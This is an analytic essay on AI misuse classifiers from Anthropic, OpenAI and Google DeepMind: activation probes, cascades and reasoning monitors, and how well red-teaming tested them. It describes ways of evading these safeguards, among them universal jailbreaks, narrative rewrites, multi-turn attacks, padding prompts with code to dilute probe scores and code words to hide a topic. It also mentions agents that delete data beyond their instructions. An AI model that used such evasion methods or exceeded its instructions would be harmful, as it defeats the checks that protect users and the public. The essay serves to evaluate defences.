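A first stage that uses a third as much compute as the second can cut total compute by at most two-thirds. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced it with a probe, a small classifier that uses the internal activations of the model it protects. These activations are long lists of numbers that each of Claude's layers computes for every token, and Claude normally discards them after use. A similar idea was too slow for *SafeRoute* because it required computing a larger model's activations, but Claude has to compute its activations anyway to write the answer.

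At token $t$, the probe joins the activations from all layers into one list $\psi_t$, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and adds everything up:

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b$$

The result $z_t$ is a score in log-odds. A score of 0 means a 50% probability that the exchange is harmful, +4 means 98%, and −4 means 2%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

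Training the probe is harder than running it because the labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score an answer while the chatbot is still writing it. The researchers changed the standard method in two ways to deal with this.

The first change is to average the scores over the latest 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16} \sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

If one odd token scores +20 and the fifteen before it score −4, the average is −2.5, which still means "probably harmless". It takes a run of suspicious tokens to raise the average enough to indicate harm. In use, the classifier switches to an exponential moving average, which blends each new score into the previous average, because it needs to store only one number between tokens.

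The second change concerns harmless openings. Suppose two conversations begin with the same question about school chemistry, but one later turns to making a weapon. The harmless conversation is labelled 0 and the other is labelled 1. Standard training penalises the probe at every token for departing from the label, so its best prediction on the shared opening is a probability of 50%, although nothing in the opening is harmful. A probe trained this way would treat ordinary chemistry questions as suspicious.

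Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the penalty at each token by the probe's own score there:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t \, \text{BCE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t / \tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s / \tau}}$$

Here $y$ is the label and $\sigma$ converts the score into a probability. BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual penalty, which is close to 0 for a confident correct prediction and about 4 for a prediction that is 98% confident and wrong. The weights $w_t$ are a softmax of the scores, so they add up to 1 and the highest-scoring tokens get nearly all of the weight. The temperature $\tau$ controls how concentrated the weights are. At a very high temperature all tokens count equally, and close to zero only the top-scoring one counts. The researchers used $\tau = 1$.

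Some invented scores show the effect.

| Exchange | Averaged scores | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful after a harmless opening | 100 tokens at −4, then 20 at +4 | 3.4 | 0.02 |
| Harmful and missed throughout | 120 tokens at −4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Harmless with one false alarm | 100 tokens at −4, one at +4 | 0.06 | 3.9 |

In the first row, the scores are low during the opening and high afterwards, as an operator would want. The low opening scores add heavily to the loss under equal weights but hardly at all under softmax weights. Scoring every token as harmless would not keep the loss low, because the weights then even out and the full penalty returns, as in the second row. In the third row, a single false alarm dominates the loss. That is appropriate for a classifier that scores an answer in progress, since one alarm is enough to cut off a harmless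 answer.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the design on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose attacks were not in the training data. The probe missed the most attacks without either change and the fewest with both. The softmax weighting also worked better than two losses from the 2025 work that train on the highest score so far. The probe did worse when it averaged over far fewer or far more than 16 tokens, or when it used fewer layers. With all layers, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded.

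The probe performed better than the small external model that had served as the first stage, and almost as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier, with all three set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. But it flagged benign scientific requests more often than the other two. WildChat consists of general conversation, so a threshold tuned on it is a poor guide to how often chemists' requests will be flagged. This weakness is tolerable in a first stage, because flagged requests go to the second stage and the chemist may never notice.

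### Soft labels made little difference

The synthetic data labels each exchange as harmful or harmless. Cunningham and colleagues had a larger classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, score the same exchanges, and they trained the probe on its probabilities instead of these hard labels. This is distillation, and it should help because a soft label of 0.6 marks a case as borderline.

The finer labels apparently did not help. In a footnote, the researchers report that hard labels led to similar performance, but they give no figures, so a small difference in either direction remains possible. One plausible reason is that the hard labels were already good, because a model wrote each example to fit a category chosen in advance. The probe may also be too simple to make use of finer labels. It stopped improving after about a quarter of the training examples, which suggests that its training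 data was not what limited its performance. Neither explanation would apply to a platform that has to label real traffic, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

### Combining the two scores

In the cascades described so far, the second stage's verdict replaces the first's. Anthropic's final system keeps both. When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5, and the system decides on a weighted average of the two scores:

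$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55 \, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45 \, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the probe gives +3, a 95% probability of harm. If the classifier mildly disagrees with −2, the final score is +0.75, or 68%. If it disagrees strongly with −5, the final score is −0.6, or 35%. The second stage can clear an exchange that worried the probe, but it has to be confident to do so. (Cunningham and colleagues do not publish the threshold for blocking, so these percentages do not translate into decisions.)

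Averaging helps when two classifiers make different mistakes. On the red-team exchanges, the Haiku classifier's ranking was closer to the smaller external classifier's than to the probe's. Combining Haiku with the probe also stopped more attacks than combining it with the smaller classifier, and used less compute. The researchers chose each pair's weight on the same data they used to test that pair, which inflates the results, but equal weights did nearly as well for Haiku and the probe.

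The recall formula for a suspicion cascade still applies, with $r_2$ now the recall of the combined score on escalated exchanges, so the probe's recall remains the upper limit on the cascade's recall. The probe scores the answer continuously, which makes this limit less restrictive. A jailbreak that looks innocent in the prompt can still trigger escalation a few hundred tokens later, so an attacker has to keep the average score down until the chatbot has finished.

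Anthropic measured the system's compute use in a shadow deployment, scoring Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the combined rule flagged 0.05% for refusal, or roughly one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. Because the probe uses almost no compute, the system averages 0.055 units of compute, about an eighth of the first cascade's 0.43. Nearly all of this saving comes from the probe's low compute use. If the probe had escalated 10% of the traffic, as the earlier first stage did, the new system would still have used less than a quarter of the old cascade's compute. Anthropic estimates that guarding Claude Opus 4 with the system would take roughly 1% extra compute.

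In an offline test, a cascade of probe and classifier stopped more attacks than the classifier alone and used a hundredth of the compute. The saving is smaller on live traffic, where the cascade escalates 5.5% of traffic and so uses about 18 times less compute than running the classifier on everything.

### What the red-teaming can support

Cunningham and colleagues compare four complete systems. The first is their own version of the 2025 design, and the compute column lists each system's compute relative to that one.

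| System | Protected model | Compute | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| First cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
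| Probe, then probe plus classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The drop in compute is far too large to be a fluke. The robustness figures are much weaker. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is the best rate in the table, but suppose that the final system were exactly as easy to break as the first cascade. One would then expect 1.7 vulnerabilities in that many attempts, and by chance the red-teamers would find one or none almost half the time. Even if the final system were no better than the 2025 design, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. (Both figures assume that attempts are independent, which is generous, since red-teamers build on what worked before.)

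The evidence for reading prompts and answers together is somewhat stronger. The three systems that do so had 8 vulnerabilities combined in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the separate classifiers. These results suggest that exchange classifiers helped and that the two cascades kept most or all of the benefit with a small fraction of the compute. It is still unclear whether the probe made the system harder to break.

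The campaigns also differed in ways that counting attempts does not correct. The protected models changed, and a newer model may refuse more on its own. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much for the first comparison, because the earlier work found that the classifiers mostly determine how robust the whole system is. For the two cascades, they raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave the red-teamers sample questions with the grading criteria, all of which should help attackers. But they also cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, so someone with an attack that worked on six of the eight may have had less reason to submit it. The number of attempts is also approximate. It includes only people who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude users who weren't really red-teaming, and the refusals came from the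 classifiers being tested.

In an estimated 1,736 hours of trying, no red-teamer found an attack on the final system that worked on all eight questions. The first cascade's bounty programme also found no universal jailbreak, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system may well be better, but the failure to find a universal jailbreak in a bounty programme is poor evidence that none exists.

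Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. In the table, the researchers' own version of the 2025 design refuses only 0.073%, so the drop from that baseline is about a third. The final system also refuses more than the first cascade did, 0.050% against 0.036%. A stricter classifier stops more attacks, so some of the apparent gain in robustness may have come from refusing more. A refusal rate over all traffic also doesn't separate blocked attacks from blocked harmless requests, such as chemistry homework.

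### The classifiers Anthropic deployed later in 2026

Anthropic has since extended the design from weapons to hacking. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, a probe screens all traffic for harmful cyber use and sends what it flags to a separate language model. The final decision combines the model's verdict with the probe's. Anthropic trained these classifiers on examples of harmful exchanges, then repeatedly added attacks generated by automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because they could enable widespread abuse.

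The outside testing of Opus 5's cyber safeguards was much smaller than the bounty programmes. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 100 hours and completed one of the sample tasks, with prompting so specific that Anthropic doesn't expect it to work readily on other tasks. 10a Labs completed none in about 16 hours, and an automated attacker from Gray Swan completed none with 150 attempts per task. In Anthropic's own test, an attacking model rarely succeeded, even though it had 400 calls, could detect when the classifiers blocked it, and could rewind the conversation to try another approach.

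Harmful and legitimate requests are harder to separate in cybersecurity, because defenders look for the same software flaws as attackers. Anthropic therefore uses what it calls a safety margin. It blocks requests that don't look very clearly safe, and accepts that this will stop some harmless work. It made the margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. For Opus 5 it relaxed the policy to let people search source code for vulnerabilities, but it still blocks the same search in compiled programs, where the person looking is more often an attacker. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that the classifiers' trigger rate on one benchmark, FrontierBench, fell from 42% to 5%. Both rates are far above 0.05%, but a refusal rate averaged over all of a chatbot's users can be that low even when people in one profession run into the classifiers every day.

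Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, describes the same cyber policy as Opus 5's, but Anthropic has temporarily widened the safety margin against jailbreaks again while it works to reduce false positives. Anthropic had found no jailbreak of critical severity, the top level of its own scale. The scale takes into account how much an attack helps, how many tasks it works on, and how easily others could find and use it.

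A classifier also has to be running. In the bounty programme for a prototype of the original classifiers, one red-teamer appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a response. A far larger gap came to light in August 2026. Anthropic had deployed its biological-weapons classifiers in May 2025 but did not run them on contractors' chats until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Measuring recall on screened traffic would not have revealed either problem.

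Since June 2026, Anthropic has also had a second, slower check on what the real-time classifiers let through. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude writes a short safety assessment of a conversation right after answering. The assessments go to offline review and don't block anything. On Fable 5, they caught 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. The check covers a large part of all traffic, not only what the probe escalates, so it can find harmful conversations that the probe cleared. However, the 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't account for harmful conversations that both miss.

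## OpenAI's topic classifier and reasoning monitor

Cunningham and colleagues trained Anthropic's first stage to recognise suspicious exchanges. OpenAI's first stage has the simpler task of detecting whether a conversation is about biology, and all judgements about harm are made in the second stage. The first stage therefore escalates harmless questions, such as a student's about vaccines, as well as dangerous ones, such as a terrorist's about anthrax.

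OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the design. ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, can browse websites, run commands and edit spreadsheets for a user. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it applied the safeguards that its internal rules require for a model with that ability.

The first tier is a fast classifier that detects biology. The second is a reasoning model that places the agent's response in a taxonomy of biological threats, which determines whether the user may see it. The taxonomy has three main categories:

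- Weaponization covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as evading the checks that companies run on DNA orders.
- High-risk dual use covers help that would make a real difference to someone designing, modifying, growing or deploying a self-replicating agent, even for a vaccine.
- Low-risk dual use covers general explanations that would not directly enable laboratory work.

The last two are hard to tell apart because the difference depends on how much an answer would help someone working in a lab. The topic classifier does not need to distinguish them. Both tiers cover all of the agent's traffic, checking the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answer.

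### Scores for the two tiers

OpenAI tested the tiers separately, on different data.

| | Topic classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Separate biology from everything else | Separate weaponization and high-risk dual use from other biology |
| Test data | Prompts and answers that resemble production traffic, with synthetic labels | Hard cases, with labels from biology experts |
| Recall | 96.0% | 83.8% |
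| Precision | 73.7% | 64.7% |
| F1 | 0.834 | 0.730 |

The first recall figure partly reflects OpenAI's choice of threshold, which it set to catch at least 95% of biology content. The synthetic labels presumably came from a language model, so the 96% measures agreement with that model. A conversation disguised well enough to fool both the classifier and that model would not count as a miss.

At this recall and precision, the classifier escalates 96 of every 100 biology items in the traffic, along with about 34 items on other subjects. If biology made up 2% of traffic (an invented figure), the second tier would review 2.6%. Most of the escalated items are about biology, so even a perfect topic classifier would reduce the second tier's load by less than a quarter.

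The cascade's real recall on harmful content could be above or below 80%, the product of the two tiers' recalls on their test sets. The formula $R = r_1 \times r_2$ requires the share of *harmful* biology content that the first tier escalates, but 96% is the share of all biology content, nearly all of it presumably harmless. The share for harmful content could be higher, because detailed weapons questions are full of biology, or lower, because attackers disguise them. The monitor's 83.8% comes from a deliberately difficult set that included jailbreaks an earlier version had missed and cases on the border between high and low risk, so the monitor would probably do better on ordinary harmful requests.

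About a third of what the monitor flagged in the hard set was acceptable. OpenAI says that it favoured recall over precision and that the safeguards will sometimes block safe uses.

Three weeks later, OpenAI used the same two models to guard GPT-5. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI did not test them further. But GPT-5's answers differ from the agent's, and outside developers could also use GPT-5, so some of its traffic may differ from ChatGPT's. Either difference could change both models' recall.

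### Human review and bans

OpenAI expects that an attacker would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months to cause severe harm, so it does not rely on the monitor to stop every message. If the monitor had an independent 80% chance of catching each harmful request, ten in a row would get through about once in ten million tries. The chances are no longer independent if the attacker has a universal jailbreak, which works on many requests without changes, and OpenAI concentrates its testing on finding such jailbreaks.

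An attacker who tries repeatedly also risks having their account reviewed and banned. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), a blocked response triggers an automated review and, if necessary, a human one. For ChatGPT agent, the reviewers include experts on biological threats. OpenAI bans users who try to create such a threat, looks for banned users who return under new accounts, and may notify the police in extreme cases.

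To test this process, OpenAI ran two days of traffic from its red-teamers through it. Every red-teamer active in that period ended up in the queue for high-risk human review, and staff banned their accounts. This was a fairly easy test, because people who attack a system all day leave more evidence than someone who asks one harmful question a week.

Enforcement is harder when people use OpenAI's models through a developer's app. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a field that lets developers identify which user sent each request, so that OpenAI can ban one person without cutting off the whole app. OpenAI may also withhold an answer to a flagged user until the monitor has cleared it, or run the monitor during generation and interrupt the answer.

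Before the agent's release, 16 red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI patched each problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, which began on an earlier model with earlier safeguards. Its testers could read the monitor's reasoning and the policy text, which ordinary attackers can't. OpenAI patched all seven attacks. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested the agent for 40 hours and found three attacks that got past some but not all of the defences. It warned that the system relies heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure.

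Most of these attacks also had to overcome the agent's own training. On the red-teamers' hard prompts, the agent gave a safe response 87.9% of the time without the monitor. The number of successful attacks on the whole system is therefore a poor measure of either tier's recall.

### Cybersecurity and paused answers

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) extends the two tiers to cybersecurity. The topic classifier now checks for content in either domain, and the second tier is a "safety reasoner" similar to gpt-oss-safeguard.

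OpenAI lets users study security, debug software and search for flaws in code with a person in charge. It blocks most users from running automated vulnerability research at scale or chaining exploits together. These uses all fall under the same topic, so the safety reasoner has to distinguish the allowed ones from the blocked ones.

For Sol and Terra, the two more capable models in the family, OpenAI also added activation classifiers, which read the model's internal activations as Anthropic's probe does. One of their two jobs is to detect the topic, alongside an updated version of the older topic classifier. The system escalates an item if either kind of classifier flags it, so a disguised conversation has to get past both. This should raise recall but also increase escalations.

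The other job is to detect harm directly in higher-risk uses. If the activations suggest that the model is about to write something harmful, the system stops sending the answer to the user while a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms the harm, the system blocks the answer. Otherwise, it resumes sending it, so a false alarm from the activation classifier only delays the answer briefly. The pause may also reduce a problem that OpenAI had acknowledged in ChatGPT agent, where users could briefly see disallowed information in the agent's visible steps before the system blocked the final answer.

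For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published the recall of the whole cascade, which removes the need to combine figures from different tests.

| | Overall | Prompts | Generated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 94.8% | 87.7% | 89.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 80.6% | 74.9% | 79.8% |

The test set was again hard. It mixed borderline and plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour not yet seen in use. The table therefore doesn't estimate the share of harmful traffic that the system catches, and it gives no false positive rate. The system missed nearly one in five cybersecurity cases in the test set, compared with about one in 19 biology cases.

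The columns also suggest how much it helps to check both the prompt and the answer, assuming the overall figure counts a case as caught when the system flags either one. If misses on the two were independent, overall recall would be about 99% for biology and 95% for cybersecurity. The actual cybersecurity figure is only 0.8 points higher than the figure for answers alone, which would mean that when the system missed the answer, it almost always missed the prompt too.

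Red-teaming also showed that cybersecurity misuse was harder to prevent. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and some allowed long agentic tasks such as developing exploits. The testers again had far more access than a real attacker would. OpenAI worked to block the specific attacks they reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI's own automated search for jailbreaks used more than 700,000 GPU hours. With blocking switched off, the best jailbreak it found let Sol solve 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, close to its normal 83.6%. With the safeguards on, Sol solved 10.0% using the same jailbreak, and after further fixes it solved none. The 10.0% result is more informative than the final zero, because OpenAI had already studied the attack before retesting it.

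### Changes for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the same two tiers and activation classifiers. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its framework. For accounts that look risky, OpenAI now makes the model refuse more requests and gives the monitors more context. This matters because someone can split a harmful project into steps that each look acceptable.

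OpenAI also added a separate monitor for agents that exceed their user's instructions, for example by deleting data without permission. It reads the agent's reasoning and actions while the agent works, and can pause or end the conversation. It does not replace either tier, and harmful actions can happen before it intervenes.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1%. These figures combine the model's own refusals with the monitor's blocks, and OpenAI had also changed the model's refusal training.

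### A second stage that reads its policy

An ordinary classifier learns a policy only from examples that people have labelled, so changing the policy requires new labels and retraining. OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner, like gpt-oss-safeguard, takes the policy itself as input. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reaching the same judgements as human experts.

If OpenAI decides that a certain kind of laboratory advice is safe, it can edit a paragraph of its policy instead of relabelling thousands of conversations. It often launches a new model under strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks. These changes don't affect the topic classifier, because whether a conversation is about biology doesn't depend on how strict the policy is. A first stage trained to recognise harm might need retraining whenever the definition of harm expands. OpenAI needs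 a new topic classifier only when it adds a topic, as it did with cybersecurity.

OpenAI used the same approach for the two open gpt-oss-safeguard models it released in October 2025. Other developers can supply their own policies or use ready-made ones, such as the rules for protecting teenagers announced in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the models with a version of GPT-5, Safety Reasoner, and the general-purpose models OpenAI made them from. In the first test, a model had to apply several policies to each text at once, and its answer counted as correct only if it was right on every policy.

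| Model | Right on every policy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The scores in the first column understate the models' accuracy on individual policies. With ten policies, a model that was right 93% of the time on each would score about 48% if its errors were independent. The safety training added 11 to 14 points on this test but only about 2 to 4 on the two public datasets, so it seems to have helped most with applying several written policies together.

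The smaller safeguard model does nearly as well as the larger one, and slightly better on ToxicChat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the larger model has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them for each token, while the smaller one has 21 billion and uses 3.6 billion. The larger model may not be worth the extra hardware for a second stage that reads one policy at a time.

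A dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than the policy-reading model, and OpenAI suggests considering one for more complex risks. The policy-reading model is most useful when a risk is new, examples are scarce or the rules keep changing.

A model that follows written instructions might also follow instructions in the content it is judging. In one test, the system message told the model not to say "access granted", and the user message was designed to make it say the phrase. The larger safeguard model resisted 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%, both less often than the models they came from. OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting, for which it does not recommend the models, so the result doesn't show how often instructions in a malicious post would cause the classifier to misjudge it. Anyone deploying one of these models as a second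 stage should test that. The model's written reasoning can also contain invented claims about the policy, which a human reviewer might believe.

### Disguised topics and legitimate specialists

A topic filter is hard to evade with a false story about intent. Someone who pretends to be developing a vaccine may get a low score from a harm classifier, but the conversation is still about biology, so the topic filter sends it to the reasoning monitor. This avoids many of the errors in which other first stages confidently score harmful content as safe. Filtering by topic also makes the monitor's misses easier to find later, because harmful biology conversations are much more common among the escalated conversations than in a random sample of all traffic. When OpenAI improves the monitor, it could rerun it on the escalated conversations, as far as its data retention rules allow.

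An attacker can instead hide the topic. Code words can make a question about a pathogen look like one about cooking, and an agent may do a calculation for a laboratory in a spreadsheet with no biological terms. Checking prompts, tool calls and answers gives the classifier several chances to detect the topic. Activation classifiers may help further, since the model has to interpret the code words correctly to give a useful answer. The published recall is for ordinary biology content, so it doesn't show how well either method works against deliberate disguise.

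A topic filter burdens legitimate specialists most. If the monitor wrongly blocks 1% of harmless biology messages, a virologist who sends 40 a day will have one blocked every two or three days, while someone who asks one biology question a month will have one blocked in about eight years. A better topic classifier would not help the virologist, because those messages are about biology.

The affected group is larger in cybersecurity. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Users can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the newer safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including tasks that don't appear directly related to cybersecurity.

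OpenAI's remedy is to give vetted users more permissive settings. Biologists can apply through their organisations, and security researchers can also apply as individuals. OpenAI still monitors these users and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. On one set of tasks, Astra had to write proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. It completed 2.4% of them under the standard safeguards and 92% with the access OpenAI gives approved defenders. The difference shows how much useful work the default settings block and how much an attacker would gain by taking over an approved account. OpenAI lists compromised trusted accounts among the threats it plans for, and requires individual members to turn on extra account security to keep this access.

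## Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini when inputs change

Google DeepMind, like Anthropic and OpenAI, screens for hacking with probes, which are classifiers that read a model's activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes what went wrong when probes for Gemini were trained on one kind of prompt and tested on others.

The probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and classify only the user's input. The researchers trained them on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short prompts. The test data included prompts of roughly 900,000 tokens, which the researchers made by attaching whole code repositories to a short request. It also included conversations that become malicious over several turns, known jailbreaks, and attacks that a language model had rewritten to hide their purpose.

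### Why long prompts break a probe

A probe computes a score for every token and then has to pool these scores into one for the whole prompt. The simplest method is to take the mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$, $w$ is a list of learned weights and $n$ is the number of tokens. Suppose every token of a harmful request scores +4 and every other token scores −4. A harmful request of 100 tokens with 20 tokens of pleasantries has a mean of +2.7, which is clearly suspicious. If the user adds 900,000 tokens of code, the mean falls to −3.999, less than 0.001 above the code's score alone. In the tests, a linear probe with mean pooling missed 13.7% of the short attacks and 99.1% of the long ones.

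An attention probe takes a weighted mean, so it can learn to give suspicious tokens more weight:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The probe computes each token's score $v_j$ and importance $s_j$ from the activations. Weighting tokens by importance only delays the dilution of suspicious tokens as the prompt grows. If a suspicious token has 150 times the weight of an ordinary one, 100 suspicious tokens hold 94% of the total weight among 900 ordinary tokens, but only 1.6% among 900,000. The attention probe missed 10.0% of the short attacks and 87.9% of the long ones. It flagged none of the harmless long prompts, although Kramár and colleagues write that this kind of probe flags too much on long prompts.

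Taking the highest token score avoids dilution, because harmless code can't lower a maximum. It can raise one, though, and every extra token is another chance of a false peak. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, and tokens are independent, a harmless prompt of $n$ tokens triggers the probe with probability

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^n$$

which is 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 59% for 900,000. Real tokens are not independent, but the results follow the same pattern. One version of a design called MultiMax learns 20 different ways of scoring tokens, takes the maximum of each and adds them up. It caught every long attack but flagged 82.1% of the harmless long prompts, compared with 1.1% of the harmless short ones.

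### Pooling over short windows

The design that the researchers selected for further tests slides a window of 10 tokens along the prompt. It takes the attention-weighted mean inside each window and keeps the highest:

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{s_j}}, \qquad \text{score} = \max_t \bar v_t$$

Code outside the window can't dilute a harmful passage inside it, and a single odd token usually matters less because its neighbours pull the mean down. (The actual probe does this with ten sets of learned weights.)

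Another design came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that perform best. After about 2,500 attempts, it produced an elaborate variant of MultiMax that uses the lowest scores as well as the highest. The search used errors on some long prompts as feedback, so this probe's results are weaker evidence about whether training on short prompts is enough.

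The table gives error rates for some of these probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to act as a classifier. The "flagged" rates are for harmless inputs, and the "missed" rates are for attacks.

| Classifier | Long, flagged | Long, missed | Multi-turn, flagged | Multi-turn, missed | Rewritten, missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 8.2% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
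| Linear, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 75.4% | 5.4% | 14.2% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.3% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.2% | 1.3% | 4.9% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 2.4% |
| Attention in windows (selected) | 1.2% | 3.0% | 11.5% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| AlphaEvolve | 1.7% | 4.8% | 6.6% | 32.1% | 27.6% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 19.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

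The weighted error also covers short prompts and known jailbreaks. The published figures are consistent with an average that gives 88% of the weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 9% to missed attacks, and the rest to false alarms on harmless security questions. A classifier can therefore have a low weighted error and still miss many attacks. Averaged over the five sets of attacks, the selected probe missed 17% and Flash missed 12%.

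Adding long prompts to the attention probe's training data cut its weighted error from 3.5% to 2.4%, but training cost 22 times as much because the activations of million-token prompts did not fit into the accelerators' memory. Better pooling gave the selected probe about three-quarters of that improvement without any long prompts in its training data. On public datasets without this shift to longer prompts, an ordinary attention probe did as well as the new designs.

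Pooling helped less with multi-turn attacks. The selected probe missed about a quarter of them, twice as many as Flash. One reason may be that a conversation can be malicious as a whole without containing any ten tokens that look bad. The training data also contained only 41 multi-turn attacks. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both good pooling and varied training data, but they report no comparison of probes trained with and without the multi-turn examples. The harmless multi-turn test set also seems small, since every error rate on it is a multiple of 1/61. The gap between the selected probe and AlphaEvolve's on that set is therefore three conversations.

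Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each short attack as a narrative that hid the request. An attack counted only if the answer was at least as harmful as the answer a Gemini model without safety training gave to the plain request. The selected probe missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks, compared with 8.6% of the original short ones. The researchers call this adaptive red-teaming, but the attacker made only one attempt. They had also tried giving the attacker ten turns and telling it whether each attempt had worked, but repeating the first attempt ten times worked better. Skilled people would presumably make better use of the feedback. The probe did better on jailbreaks from the existing literature, missing 2.4%, while Flash missed 8.7%.

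### Deferring to Gemini 2.5 Flash

Kramár and colleagues combined the selected probe with Flash in a deferral cascade. This probe can flag a prompt without the second stage, unlike the probe in Anthropic's cascade.

The researchers choose which band of scores to defer by sorting prompts by probe score and starting as if all of them went to Flash. They then reassign prompts to the probe one end of the list at a time, always choosing the end that adds less weighted error per Flash call avoided. The error falls at first because the probe correctly classifies some prompts that Flash gets wrong. The two thresholds are set where the error is lowest, and they need not be symmetrical. An operator might have to alternate at random between two bands to meet an exact budget, but the researchers warn that an attacker could exploit this by resending a prompt until it gets through.

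At its lowest-error setting, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either model alone. The paper gives the share of queries escalated at that setting as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. Escalating more queries increased the error again. A cheaper setting still beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every budget, even with its thinking tokens counted as free.

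If the cascade escalated a random 8% of prompts, its weighted error would be about 2.6%, close to the probe's. It can beat Flash's 2.0% only if the band of scores it escalates contains a large share of the probe's mistakes. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the confidence intervals overlap and the researchers plotted the curves by sweeping thresholds on the test data. They also report only the cascade's overall error, so readers can't tell how many rewritten attacks scored below the band and never reached Flash.

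### Probes for high-stakes conversations

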